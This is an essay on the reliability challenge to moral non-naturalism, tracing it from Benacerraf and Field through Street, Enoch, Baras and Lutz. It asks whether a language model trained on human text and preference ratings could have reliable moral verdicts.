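# The reliability challenge to moral knowledge, and whether a trained AI could meet it

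## Moral facts that cause nothing, and machines that learn from text

Moral non-naturalism is the view that there are objective moral facts that are neither identical nor reducible to the kinds of facts the sciences study. On a common reading, these facts also have no effects, so they do not cause anyone to believe or write anything. Anyone who accepts this and also thinks people know a good deal about right and wrong must explain how human opinion came to agree with facts that did nothing to shape it. Philosophers call the demand for this explanation the reliability challenge. The same question now arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which have learned from human-written text to answer moral questions fluently.

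### What non-naturalists hold

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) compares "Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise" with "Nyx is a black cat". Both look like claims that purport to report a fact and are true if they report it correctly. The entry counts as a moral realist anyone who thinks that moral claims do purport to report facts and that some moral claims are true. Non-naturalists accept both points and add that moral truth does not depend on anybody's attitudes, so slavery would have been wrong even if everyone, including the slaves, had approved of it. They also hold that moral facts are not natural facts.

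The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* lists eight ways philosophers have defined "natural", including what the natural sciences study, what we can know only through experience, and what confers causal powers. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Naturalism* defines natural facts, with misgivings, as those we know scientifically. If natural properties are the ones that confer causal powers, then non-natural properties are causally inert by definition, but on some of the other definitions they need not be. The inert version is the relevant one here because worries about reliability depend on the assumption that moral properties have no causal powers.

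Suppose a man watches a bully beat a smaller child and becomes convinced that the beating is wrong. The child's cries, the look on the bully's face and the man's upbringing all help cause his conviction, but if moral facts cause nothing, the wrongness of the beating does not. Gilbert Harman contrasted this kind of case with that of a physicist who believes there is a proton in a cloud chamber. The best explanation of her belief will usually include the proton. A moral fact that causes nothing may still matter a great deal to what the man ought to do, even though it doesn't help explain why he believes the beating is wrong.

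The classic argument for such facts is in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore argued that, for any natural property, such as being pleasant, someone who understands the words can grant that a thing has it and still wonder whether the thing is good. By contrast, nobody who understands the words can grant that a man is a bachelor and wonder whether he is unmarried. Moore concluded that goodness is not a natural property. Critics reply that people could once wonder in the same way whether water was H2O, and it was. The argument is therefore less decisive than Moore supposed, but the view still has defenders. Recent ones include Russ Shafer-Landau, Derek Parfit and David Enoch, who argues that we cannot deliberate about what to do without believing in facts of this kind. John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau gave the view a book-length defence in *The Moral Universe* (2024).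 McPherson, in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, adds Jonathan Dancy, William FitzPatrick, Michael Huemer and Ralph Wedgwood to the list, and warns that some other philosophers who use the label "non-naturalism" hold significantly different views.

The reliability challenge is less of a problem for the rivals of non-naturalism. Naturalist realists think moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about what promotes happiness. We can learn such facts through ordinary observation and inquiry, so naturalists can explain moral knowledge in the same way as other empirical knowledge, though they must still explain how we discover which natural facts are the moral ones. Many naturalists also think moral facts have effects, for example that Hitler's depravity explains what he did. Constructivists hold that moral truths reflect commitments people already have, worked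 out from some special standpoint such as that of a fully rational agent, so it is not very surprising that people's moral beliefs roughly match those truths. Anti-realists hardly face the challenge at all. Non-cognitivists think "stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude, so there is no moral fact for it to match. Error theorists think moral claims are attempts to state facts but that none of them is true, so they have no reliability to explain.

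### Basic truths and why they seem necessary

Kicking a dog for fun is wrong, but it would not be if dogs had an armadillo's armour and a kick did not bother them. Väyrynen (2021), in *Against Moral Contingentism*, uses this case to separate moral principles that depend on contingent non-moral facts from "pure" moral laws that do not. A verdict on a particular act depends on even more facts. "Tom did wrong when he kicked that dog this morning" assumes that Tom kicked it, that it hurt, and that he had no excuse. Without the non-moral assumptions, something like "suffering is bad" remains. This is a candidate for a basic moral truth, which is a general moral truth that does not rest on a further moral truth. Philosophers have no agreed list of basic moral truths. Väyrynen's examples of pure laws include the utilitarian principle of the greatest happiness and Kant's categorical imperative, and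 few people accept both.

Given this distinction, the difficulty about reliability is to explain how someone comes to know a basic moral truth, such as that suffering is bad. Once she knows that and has the facts about Tom and the dog right, she can reason her way to the verdict, and her reasoning is no more mysterious than a doctor's or a mechanic's.

Basic moral truths also link the moral rigidly to the non-moral. Suppose that a bank manager wrongly embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible for a second act to be right if it matches the first in the sum, the method, how far customers trusted the manager, where the money went and all that came of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* uses this case to introduce supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect. The Open Encyclopedia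 of Cognitive Science explains the general idea in terms of duplication, where copying the underlying states also copies whatever supervenes on them.

Supervenience states a pattern without explaining it. The pattern is awkward for non-naturalists, because one would expect two quite separate sorts of fact to be able to vary independently. McPherson treats this as an objection in its own right. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that moral properties are by nature properties that things have wholly in virtue of their non-moral properties, and they accept that nothing further explains why. That dispute is about what moral facts are, and a non-naturalist could win it and still have no account of how anyone knows them.

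Most philosophers think that basic moral truths are necessary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) explains, a possible world is usually defined as a complete way things could have been, and a truth is necessary if it holds in every possible world. Some necessities are stricter than others. Nothing can travel faster than light, but that follows from the laws of nature, and many philosophers believe that those laws could have been different. Any gold atom, however, would have 79 protons even under different laws, because a substance whose atoms had some other number would not be gold. This stricter kind is called metaphysical necessity, and on the conventional view basic moral truths have it.

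Suppose "suffering is bad" holds in our world but fails in another. If some non-moral difference between the two worlds accounts for the change, then "suffering is bad" was not basic, because the basic truth would have to mention that difference, just as a full account of why kicking dogs is wrong has to mention that dogs feel pain. If nothing non-moral accounts for the change, then an agony in the other world could match one in ours in every non-moral detail and yet not be bad, which supervenience rules out. Henry Sidgwick expressed the underlying thought well over a century ago, writing that we find "an accidental or arbitrary element" in the physical world and have to put up with it, but that we cannot admit unexplained variation of that sort in right and wrong.

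Kit Fine disagrees about how strong the necessity is. Schwarz, in *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*, quotes his conclusion that necessity has three sources, the identity of things, the natural order and the normative order, none of which we can understand in terms of the others. Fine thinks the moral facts supervene on the natural ones only with normative necessity. Gideon Rosen takes up the idea in *What is normative necessity?* (2020), where he defines a truth as normatively necessary if it would have held whatever the non-normative facts had been. In *The Modal Status of Moral Principles* he compares moral laws with laws of nature, which many people regard as contingent in the strict sense and necessary in a weaker one. Hattiangadi, in *Moral Supervenience*, also denies that the moral supervenes with metaphysical necessity, arguing from what we can conceive to what is possible.

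This position implies that a world could match ours in every non-moral respect and still have different moral laws. Väyrynen considers this reason enough to reject it. He imagines a man, Wayne, who is exactly like him in all non-moral respects but lives in a world where act-utilitarianism is true, so Wayne must do whatever produces the most happiness. The moral laws of Väyrynen's own world forbid certain acts even when they would do more good. The two men's obligations differ only because they happen to live in different worlds. Väyrynen objects that moral requirements would then be as arbitrary as the result of a lottery, and it would be hard to see what authority they could have over either man.

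The disagreement has only a limited effect on questions about reliability. Even Rosen's weaker necessity guarantees that the basic moral truths would have been the same whatever the non-moral facts had been, including what people believe and what text a machine learns from.

### Losing the support for a belief

You see a jacket in a shop window and believe it is red. If the shop assistant tells you the jacket is white, she gives you evidence against your belief. If she tells you instead that a red lamp lights the window, you learn nothing about the jacket's colour, and it may still be red. But its appearance no longer supports your belief, because a white jacket would look the same under that lamp.

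Philosophers follow John Pollock in calling the first sort of evidence rebutting and the second undercutting. The epistemologist Matthew McGrath says that rebutters strike "against the target proposition itself", while undercutters strike at the connection between that proposition and your ground for believing it. Kelp makes the same point in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat* about a surface under red light, where you learn that you can't tell by sight whether the surface is red or white.

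People who press the reliability challenge suggest that our moral convictions may have formed in a way that had nothing to do with their truth, and that once we notice this we should trust them less. They don't offer evidence that the convictions are false, for example that cruelty is fine.

### How a language model comes to have moral verdicts

Before today's chatbots, Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, distinguished two ways a machine might help with moral knowledge. A realist could aim for a "moral microscope", a machine that detects moral properties people miss. A more modest engineer could aim to simulate human moral judgment, including its flaws, which they compared to modeling the weather. They suggested that the microscope could work by detecting the effects of moral properties, among other ways, and noted that this assumes,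 as prominent forms of naturalism do, that moral properties have effects. If moral facts are inert, there are no effects to detect. A language model looks much more like the simulation, and how it arrives at its moral verdicts depends on how developers make it.

The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs it over an enormous collection of mostly human writing, such as web pages, novels, sermons, court judgments and forum arguments. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or piece of a word. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then shifts all the weights very slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. This process continues through trillions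 of words. A prediction scores well if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Still, a model cannot predict how a paragraph about cruelty will continue unless it has learned a good deal about how people write about cruelty.

After pretraining alone, a model does little except continue text. If asked whether lying is wrong, it may produce more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Post-training teaches it to answer. People write sample replies for it to imitate, or compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. Developers also write principles and have another model grade replies against them, and in mathematics or programming they can often check answers automatically. Each method adjusts the model's weights again to make replies like the successful ones more likely. Some of this training directly concerns morality, since the people who rate replies have views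 about cruelty and honesty, and the written principles usually mention both.

Every step in this process has causes that a historian or an engineer could in principle trace. People's upbringing, feelings and the arguments they had heard led them to write what they did, and the raters made their choices for much the same reasons. If moral facts cause nothing, they had no influence on the text, the ratings or the weights.

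Here, "the model judges that *p*", where *p* is a moral claim, means that the model is stably disposed to affirm *p* across contexts: when someone asks outright, when the wording changes, when the question comes up inside a request for advice, and when the user plainly hopes for the opposite answer. A single reply does not show this. The definition leaves open whether the model believes *p*, understands it, or cares about it. People who deny that language models have beliefs can accept the definition, since reliability requires only something that can be right or wrong with some regularity.

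Two claims will serve as examples. The first is "torturing someone for amusement is wrong", which almost everyone accepts. It is close to a basic moral truth, although many would derive it from the claims that suffering is bad and that amusement is a poor excuse for causing it. Human writing is nearly unanimous about it, and post-training reinforces the same view, so we should expect a current model to judge it true in the sense just given.

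The second is "buying factory-farmed meat is wrong". Thoughtful people disagree about it for different reasons. Some doubt the non-moral premises, such as that caged hens suffer a lot or that one shopper's purchase changes how many hens a farm keeps. Others accept those premises but deny that the hens' suffering matters enough to make the purchase wrong. Like the principle about kicking dogs, the claim is contingent, and it would need a different defence if hens felt nothing. Human writing on the subject is divided, so a model may well answer with a survey of the arguments. If it always does so, it makes no judgment about whether the claim is true. A model also makes no judgment if it tells a vegan that the claim is true and a cattle farmer that it is false, however confident each reply sounds.

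## How the challenge is built, from mathematics to ethics

The reliability challenge began as a puzzle about numbers. Philosophers have revised it several times since, usually because the previous version relied on an assumption that had fallen out of favour. They began applying it to ethics only in the 2000s, and they still disagree about exactly what it requires of a non-naturalist.

### Benacerraf and the causal theory

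Paul Benacerraf published "Mathematical Truth" in 1973. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge*, he thought an account of mathematical truth had to meet two constraints. It should interpret mathematical sentences the same way as other sentences, so that "there is a prime between 8 and 12" is about a number just as "there is a village between Oxford and Reading" is about a village. It should also fit a reasonable account of how people know things. Platonists, who hold that numbers are real but abstract objects, easily meet the first constraint, but Benacerraf doubted they could meet the second.

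Benacerraf's argument relied on the causal theory of knowledge, which many philosophers then accepted. On this theory, you know that a cat is on the mat only if the cat's being there helped cause your belief, for instance because light reflected off the cat into your eyes. Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, lays out the argument in three steps. First, a person knows something only if there is an appropriate causal connection between the fact and her belief. Second, if mathematical realism is true, mathematical facts have no causal connections with anything. Therefore, if mathematical realism is true, nobody knows any mathematics. Benacerraf was a realist himself and did not accept this conclusion, but offered the argument as a puzzle for realists.

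Hardly anyone now accepts the causal theory in this form. Someone who watches a pan on a hot stove can know that the water will boil, although the future boiling cannot have caused her belief. It also seems implausible that knowing 7 is prime requires some causal influence from the number 7. Alvin Goldman, who proposed the theory in 1967, anticipated both objections. He allowed a common cause to connect a belief with a fact, as the flame does by causing both the belief and the boiling, and he restricted the theory to empirical knowledge. But as Lutz points out, these changes allow the moral realist to escape the challenge. If we know basic moral truths without observation, the restricted theory does not apply to them. And if the pain an act causes both makes the act wrong and leads us to condemn it, then a common source connects our belief with the wrongness.

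The original argument does not fit ethics very well. Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, observes that moral beliefs are about people, actions and events, which, unlike numbers, affect us all the time. Only the wrongness of an action is supposed to have no causal effect.

### Field's village in Nepal

Hartry Field's *Realism, Mathematics and Modality* (1989) removed the challenge's reliance on a theory of knowledge. Field grants the platonist that mathematical objects exist and that there may be good reasons to believe in them. He then asks how mathematicians' beliefs come to reflect the facts about these remote objects so well. If someone claimed that nearly all his beliefs about a remote village in Nepal were true, although nothing connected them with what happened there, we wouldn't need a definition of knowledge to find the claim incredible.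 Field thinks we should accept such a claim only as a last resort. He adds that if the match between mathematicians' beliefs and the facts appears impossible to explain in principle, that tends to undermine belief in mathematical objects, whatever reasons we had for it.

Field's version avoids the counterexamples to the causal theory, but its conclusion is less definite. Benacerraf's argument, if sound, would show that a realist cannot have mathematical knowledge. Field's might show that mathematicians should lose confidence in their beliefs (realistically understood), or only that platonism has a drawback to weigh against its advantages. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, takes the milder view of the moral version. He thinks that failing to explain a striking phenomenon within its scope counts against a theory, in ethics as in any other field. Clarke-Doane replies that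 the challenge would be much less interesting if it did not undermine the beliefs themselves.

### Street's dilemma and Enoch's correlation

Sharon Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) starts from the claim that natural selection had a tremendous, if indirect, influence on what people value. For example, parents who cared whether their children lived left more descendants than parents who didn't. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the independent moral truths they believe in.

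Suppose the realist answers that there is no relation. Then selection pushed our ancestors' values in directions that had nothing to do with what is really valuable. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might get there by luck. But people could conceivably have had any of a huge number of value systems, so it would be a fluke if selection had led us to the true one.

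A realist could instead say that there is a relation, and that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, much as it favoured those who noticed cliffs and predators. Street thinks this is bad science. We have to mention cliffs to explain why it helped to believe in them, because people who didn't notice them fell off. But we can explain why it helped to care for children just by pointing out that children who receive care tend to survive. Whether their survival is good adds nothing to the explanation. Klenk (2017), in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, reports that most realists reject this option. Non-naturalists have a special reason to do so, since noticing a fact that has no effects could not have helped anybody survive. Street concludes that we should accept that moral truth depends on what people value.

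Lutz complains that Street leaves it vague what a coincidence is and why believing in one should trouble a realist. David Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) defines a coincidence as a correlation without an explanation. Realists think that the moral judgments we accept are very often true and the ones we reject are very often false. Our judgments do not make the moral truths true, because those truths are independent of us, and the truths do not cause our judgments, because they are causally inert. So the realist has to believe in a striking correlation that nothing explains, which Enoch says "may just be too much to believe". Unlike Street's version, this statement of the problem does not mention evolution. Enoch is a non-naturalist and considers this the strongest epistemological objection to his own view, though he thinks he can meet it with a third-factor explanation.

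### Baras's version, premise by premise

Baras, in *Our Reliability Is In Principle Explainable*, generalizes Field's argument to any subject with inert facts. Applied to ethics, the generalized argument runs as follows.

1. The realist holds that there are moral truths, that we have moral beliefs, that the beliefs do not cause or constitute the truths, that the truths do not cause or constitute the beliefs, and that the two nevertheless correlate.
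2. This correlation is striking.
3. If the realist is right, the correlation is apparently unexplainable.
4. If a theory implies an apparently unexplainable striking correlation, that is a strong reason to believe the theory is false.
5. So we have a strong reason to reject at least one of the things the realist holds.

The rivals of non-naturalism escape the challenge by denying some part of the first premise. The premise also obscures how the match between moral beliefs and moral truths differs from an ordinary coincidence, which is that nobody has found the match by comparing a list of beliefs with a separate list of truths. The realist's theory implies the match, so she can reduce what needs explaining by claiming less. Schechter suggests, as a fallback, that we need only do significantly better than chance. But the realist can't stop claiming any reliability at all without becoming a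 sceptic.

As for the second premise, low probability alone does not make something striking. If you toss a fair coin 100 times, any particular sequence of heads and tails has a probability of 1 in 2^100, and nobody asks why that sequence came up. If you toss two coins 100 times each and the second repeats the first exactly, the match is just as improbable, but now you suspect that something connects the coins. Field has a similar example about John and Judy, who supposedly have no relationship, yet keep turning up in the same cafés, cinemas and museums all year. Baras relies on such examples and gives no definition. Plausibly, a match is striking when some connection we can easily imagine would make it far more likely than chance would. By that test, the agreement between moral belief and moral truth looks striking, because we would expect it if the truths influenced us.

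The third premise requires more than the lack of an explanation. Our ancestors had no idea how vision works, but they were still justified in trusting their eyes. When we find an unexplained correlation, we normally keep our beliefs while we look for an explanation. Baras therefore thinks that we have reason to revise them only if we have reason to believe that no explanation exists. The challenger argues that we do, because the realist has ruled out causation in either direction and the possibility that either side constitutes the other. These are the obvious kinds of explanation, but there may be others.

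Baras argues that they are not, and begins by asking what sort of explanation would satisfy us about the two coins. We want one that makes the match highly probable and is not itself wildly improbable. Calling the match a coincidence would not satisfy us. A list of the angle and velocity of each of the 200 tosses wouldn't either, since it would be just as remarkable that those conditions had all come together. Learning that both coins land heads 58.719% of the time would not help much, because that makes a perfect match about twenty times more likely but still extremely improbable.

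If basic moral truths are necessary, such an explanation may be easy to find. Let *p* be a basic moral truth and *E* an explanation of why people believe it. Since *p* could not have been false, its probability is 1, and so

P(*p* is true and people believe *p*, given *E*) = P(people believe *p*, given *E*).

If our evolution and upbringing made it 95% likely that we would believe that suffering is bad, they made it 95% likely that we would be right about it. It is like finding that two coins keep landing the same way. Once we know that the first has two heads, we only have to explain why the second kept landing heads, and a heavy bias would explain that. On this view, the realist only has to explain her moral beliefs, which is a job for psychologists and biologists.

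In an earlier paper on logic, Joshua Schechter gave an example that seems to count against this. Suppose that on every day in March the number of people who took the New York subway was prime. We could explain why each passenger travelled, and those facts would entail that the totals were prime, but the run of primes would still be mysterious. Baras answers that each passenger's trip may have been likely while the whole combination of trips was extremely unlikely, so explaining each trip didn't make the primes probable. That seems right, but it leaves his own solution with a similar problem. People disagree deeply about morality, and a person's views also change over her lifetime. She may be quite likely to condemn torture for amusement, but much less likely to hold her particular view of how much a hen's suffering counts. If nothing made it probable that she would hold a belief, nothing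 made it probable that she would hold it and be right. Baras lists this problem among his doubts.

He also worries that the realist begs the question by assuming that her moral beliefs are true. Field allows the assumption at the start, and Clarke-Doane adds that we explain the reliability of perception in the same way, since everything we know about eyes and brains comes from using our senses. But people with very different basic moral beliefs, who also thought them necessary and had an equally good account of how they came to hold them, could make the same assumption and conclude that their own beliefs were reliable. Schechter similarly thinks that Clarke-Doane's defence of moral beliefs makes it much too easy to defend any belief that people take to be necessary and could hardly have avoided.

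The fourth premise is plausible as a rule about choosing theories, as long as "strong reason" does not mean "conclusive reason". Explanations must end somewhere, and Baras admits that he cannot say where. A realist could also accept that the unexplained correlation counts against realism but argue that the alternatives have worse problems.

### Explaining is not justifying

Harman also argued that scientists rely on mathematics as well as on protons to explain what they observe, but never seem to need moral principles. W. V. O. Quine had argued that we should believe in mathematical objects because our best science cannot do without them. Some philosophers think Quine's argument also solves the Benacerraf–Field problem, and that morality is vulnerable because it has no comparable role in science.

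Clarke-Doane argues that some philosophers have confused two tasks: justifying a set of beliefs and explaining why those beliefs are reliable. Physics may give us an excellent reason to believe in numbers without explaining how our beliefs about numbers came to fit the facts. We might also explain why beliefs are reliable without justifying them. Balaguer, in *A Platonist Epistemology*, proposes that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. Any consistent mathematical theory then describes some objects correctly, so mathematicians can hardly go wrong as long as they are consistent. This would explain their reliability without giving any empirical evidence that the objects exist. A critic of moral knowledge therefore cannot move straight from "moral facts do not help to explain our moral beliefs" to "nobody can explain why those beliefs are reliable". The first claim may leave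 moral beliefs without one kind of support, but the critic needs a separate argument for the second.

Mathematics is therefore not obviously better placed than morality. In *Ethics and Mathematics*, Clarke-Doane finds it plausible that the challenge is just as strong against mathematical realism, although he says this depends on claims in the philosophy of mathematics that many people doubt. The moral realist, however, lacks one of the platonist's replies. A moral version of Balaguer's proposal would posit a vast number of properties resembling wrongness, one to fit every coherent moral practice. Schechter imagines a society whose members hold that causing gratuitous suffering is wrong, except on Tuesdays. On this proposal, they would be right about their own version of wrongness, and no version would be privileged over the others. Few people who call themselves moral realists could accept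 that.

### Whether evolution matters

Klenk argues that Street's argument doesn't need evolution. Street claims that causal forces shaped our moral beliefs and that these forces have no systematic relation to moral truth. A non-naturalist can accept both claims, because she never thought that we come to know moral facts causally. She may think we grasp them by rational intuition or in some other non-causal way. To rule this out, the critic has to argue that nobody could have reliable beliefs about facts that are causally inert and independent of us. But that is the Benacerraf–Field challenge, and once the critic has established it, the claims about evolution add nothing to the argument.

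One might reply that learning where a belief came from often does give us a new reason to doubt it. If Alf learns that he has swallowed a drug that ruins his mathematical judgment, he gains a new reason to doubt his sums, even if numbers have no causal effects. Klenk answers that we stipulate that the drug leaves Alf no reliable way to do mathematics, while a critic of moral realism cannot stipulate the same about evolution and morality without begging the question. The critic could instead try to show that evolution has misled us, just as one might show that a car's thermometer is picking up heat from the engine because it reads 7 degrees when the temperature is minus 5. But she would need to know which moral beliefs are false, and if her argument casts doubt on all moral beliefs, she has nothing to check them against.

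Schechter agrees that evolution only makes vivid a worry that realists should already have had, though he allows that it may matter against naturalists, who can appeal to causes. This is a convincing account of where the problem comes from, but the origins of our moral beliefs still matter to some of the replies. Baras's reply requires some history that made those beliefs probable, and Clarke-Doane notes that a cultural history could undermine them by showing that we might easily have had different ones. Likewise, replacing natural selection with gradient descent neither creates nor removes the challenge for language models, but the details of training affect which replies a model's developer could use.

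### Lutz's "becausal" condition

Lutz thinks that philosophers since Field have mistaken a metaphysical challenge for an epistemological one. None of the premises in Baras's reconstruction mentions knowledge or justification. They describe a pattern that a theory cannot explain, namely that moral facts line up with our moral beliefs in the actual world. The objection from supervenience has the same form, but its pattern is the match between moral and non-moral facts across possible worlds. Lutz considers both objections metaphysical and thinks one reply can meet them. If certain natural facts make acts wrong and also cause our moral beliefs, they explain both patterns. A sceptic may ask why we should believe that natural facts make anything wrong, but that is a request for justification, which Field had set aside.

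Two principles might turn the argument back into one about knowledge. The first is that a person knows something about a subject only if most of her beliefs about it are true and there is an explanation of why. But someone who believes many conspiracy theories about the Kennedy assassination still knows that Kennedy was shot. The second is that the method behind a belief must be one that would give true results in a range of circumstances. Lutz has a counterexample to this too. A stage hypnotist picks a claim at random and makes Connie believe, whenever she hears a bell, that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen. Her method can produce only that belief, and the belief is necessarily true, so the method never fails. Yet she seems to be right by accident. One could object that the hypnotist might easily have picked a falsehood. Lutz replies that this concerns how Connie acquired the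 method, not how it works, and the reply depends largely on whether we can separate the two.

The problem, Lutz suggests, is that Connie believes the claim, but not because it is true. He proposes a "becausal" condition, on which a person knows something without inferring it only if the fact itself directly explains the experiences or other mental states on which she bases her belief. The explanation need not be causal. We can know that bachelors are unmarried, for example, because relations between our ideas partly make up our thoughts. The condition doesn't apply to our knowledge that the water will boil, because we infer that from what we already know. Lutz requires a direct connection because indirect ones are too easy to find. If we go back far enough, the Big Bang is a common cause of everything.

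Lutz concludes that non-natural moral facts never directly explain our mental states, so we cannot know them without inference. The first claim follows almost immediately from his definition of natural facts as those with the power to explain our observations. Non-naturalists who define "natural" differently may object, but those who accept that moral facts are inert have little room to object unless they can show that moral facts help to constitute our thoughts. His explanatory condition on non-inferential knowledge is more open to dispute. Lutz concedes that a full defence of it would require solving the Gettier problem, the question of what knowledge requires beyond justified true belief. He also leaves open whether we could infer moral truths from non-moral ones, although he doubts it.

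### Four things a realist might have to show

Field and Enoch ask the realist to explain a correlation, and she may use moral claims in her explanation. Other critics want her to show that moral beliefs are safe, meaning that the method behind them could not easily have produced false ones. Darwin suggested that if people grew up in the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If our own basic convictions could easily have been that different, they are not safe. A third demand is that the beliefs be sensitive, meaning that we would not have held them had they been false. Richard Joyce appeals to this demand when he imagines a world without moral requirements, where natural selection gives people the same moral convictions we have. Lutz asks for an explanatory connection between the fact and the belief.

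A realist might meet one of these demands and fail another. Connie's belief is safe but has no connection with the fact that makes it true. Conversely, Clarke-Doane argues that even if mathematical truths help to explain why we believe them, we might easily have believed different mathematics. He also holds that something can undercut a set of beliefs only if it casts doubt on their safety or sensitivity, a principle he calls modal security. If he is right, Lutz's demand is unnecessary.

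The choice also affects how we could apply the challenge to a language model. A model's verdicts can meet or fail the first three demands whether or not the model has beliefs. Lutz's condition concerns the mental states on which a person bases a belief, so to apply it to a model, we would first have to say what in the model plays the role of those states.

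## What gradient descent on human text responds to

Engineers can write down exactly what a language model's training rewarded, which nobody can do for a person's upbringing. Pretraining and post-training each adjust the weights to improve a quantity defined by a formula. We can therefore check whether moral facts make any difference to these formulas.

### The pretraining loss

Take a passage that breaks off in mid-sentence. Let *h*(*w*) be the proportion of human text that continues this passage with the token *w*, meaning a word or piece of a word, and let *m*(*w*) be the probability that the model gives to *w*. The model's loss on the passage is its average negative log-probability for the next token:

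loss = −Σ *h*(*w*) log *m*(*w*)

If we add and subtract Σ *h*(*w*) log *h*(*w*), the loss splits into two parts:

loss = −Σ *h*(*w*) log *h*(*w*) + Σ *h*(*w*) log [*h*(*w*) / *m*(*w*)]

The first part is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text. Averaged over all passages, the pretraining loss is the sum of the same two parts. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves this and points out that the entropy does not depend on the weights, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the text's exactly, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of human writing. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) likewise treats minimising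 the expected loss as equivalent to minimising this divergence.

Suppose that 60% of the writers who begin "buying factory-farmed meat is" continue with "wrong" and 40% continue with "fine". A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.97 bits, which is the entropy of the text. A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 2.67 bits, because its divergence from the text adds 1.70 bits. These figures are the same whether or not buying such meat is wrong. If it is wrong, the second model has the higher loss even though it puts nearly all its probability on the true answer.

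A language model gives each token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score for *w* is *m*(*w*) − *h*(*w*), so gradient descent lowers the score of a token the model predicts too often and raises the score of one it predicts too rarely. In practice the developer can only estimate *h*(*w*) from samples of text, and training stops before *m* matches *h* exactly.

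*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes the distribution of continuations in the data as an implicit teacher. If this is right, a model's average uncertainty about the next token should equal its average loss once training has converged. The paper tests this prediction on the OLMo 2 family of models. The two were equal on the data each model was last trained on, but after further training on example answers, they no longer matched on the original pretraining data.

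Even a perfect match would leave a lot of uncertainty. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) puts the entropy of a sample of 10,000 texts at about 0.71 bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one English letter. Some of this uncertainty comes from disagreement between writers, and a model can reduce its loss by using clues about who is writing. When the topic is factory-farmed meat, it will do better if it expects "wrong" on a vegan forum and "fine" in a farming magazine. A model fresh from pretraining may therefore have no stable verdict on the matter.

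### What the ratings add

Post-training narrows this range of voices. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a number *r*. The preference formula is:

P(a rater prefers reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed this formula in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If two replies have equal rewards, the predicted chance of preferring A is 50%, and if A is two points ahead, it is 88%. The developer chooses the reward model's weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then adjusts the language model to maximise

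average reward − β × divergence from the model as it was before this stage

where β is a number that controls how far the model may move. Some developers skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, using a version of the same formula.

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) mentions a system that learned to do a backflip from a thousand bits of feedback on which of two attempts looked more like one. The method is attractive because recognising a backflip is much easier than doing one. Those raters could see the backflip, whereas raters who compare two replies about kicking dogs can see each reply's claims and how well they are argued, and know that dogs feel pain. If moral facts are inert, the wrongness of kicking dogs has no effect on which reply they choose.

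Tests can check a program without relying on human opinion, but *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that ethical justifications have no comparable verifier. In its experiment, a model argued about moral dilemmas and then judged its own arguments in pairs, using standard measures of argument quality. The results provided the reward for training. The model rated arguments much as human annotators did, but rewarding arguments in this way risks selecting for how they sound. The training made models more decisive but also pliable.

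Post-training adjusts what pretraining produced. Across 66 pairs of models before and after fine-tuning, Kishino and colleagues found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte, compared with 2.2 between models of different types. They measured this on general text, so answers to moral questions could have changed much more.

### Where the moral facts stand

Each update to the weights depends on the current weights, the text or ratings, and the developer's settings, including the random seed. If all of these stayed the same but the moral facts were different, every gradient would be the same. The same point holds even if basic moral truths could not have been different. A utilitarian and a Kantian disagree about what those truths are, but if they each recalculated the whole training run, they would get the same numbers at every step.

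The same is true of non-moral facts. If the Moon were twice as far away but the text stayed the same, the gradients would not change. A model can still learn the Moon's distance because astronomers measured it and wrote down the result, and they would have written a different result had the distance been different. The challenge for moral verdicts therefore depends on how people formed their moral opinions before expressing them in the text and ratings used for training.

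Natural facts affect people, people produce text and ratings, the text and ratings determine how training changes a model's weights, and the weights determine its verdicts. Suppose Tom kicks his dog and it yelps. A neighbour who grew up with dogs hears it, feels sick, and writes an angry post on a local forum. A developer includes the forum in a training set, and training adjusts the weights slightly so that "cruel" becomes more likely after sentences like hers. Later, a rater who was taught to be gentle with animals prefers a reply that condemns dog-kicking to one that excuses it. When a user asks whether it is all right to kick a dog, the model answers that it is wrong.

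On the non-naturalist's view, the wrongness of Tom's kick depends on natural facts too, such as the dog's pain and his lack of an excuse. But those facts do not cause the wrongness, and the wrongness has no effect on the neighbour, the rater or the weights. The basic truth that suffering is bad does not depend even on facts like these, since it would hold if no dog had ever felt pain. A naturalist can reply that if being wrong just is causing needless suffering, then wrongness is among the facts that upset the neighbour, and it helps to cause the model's answer.

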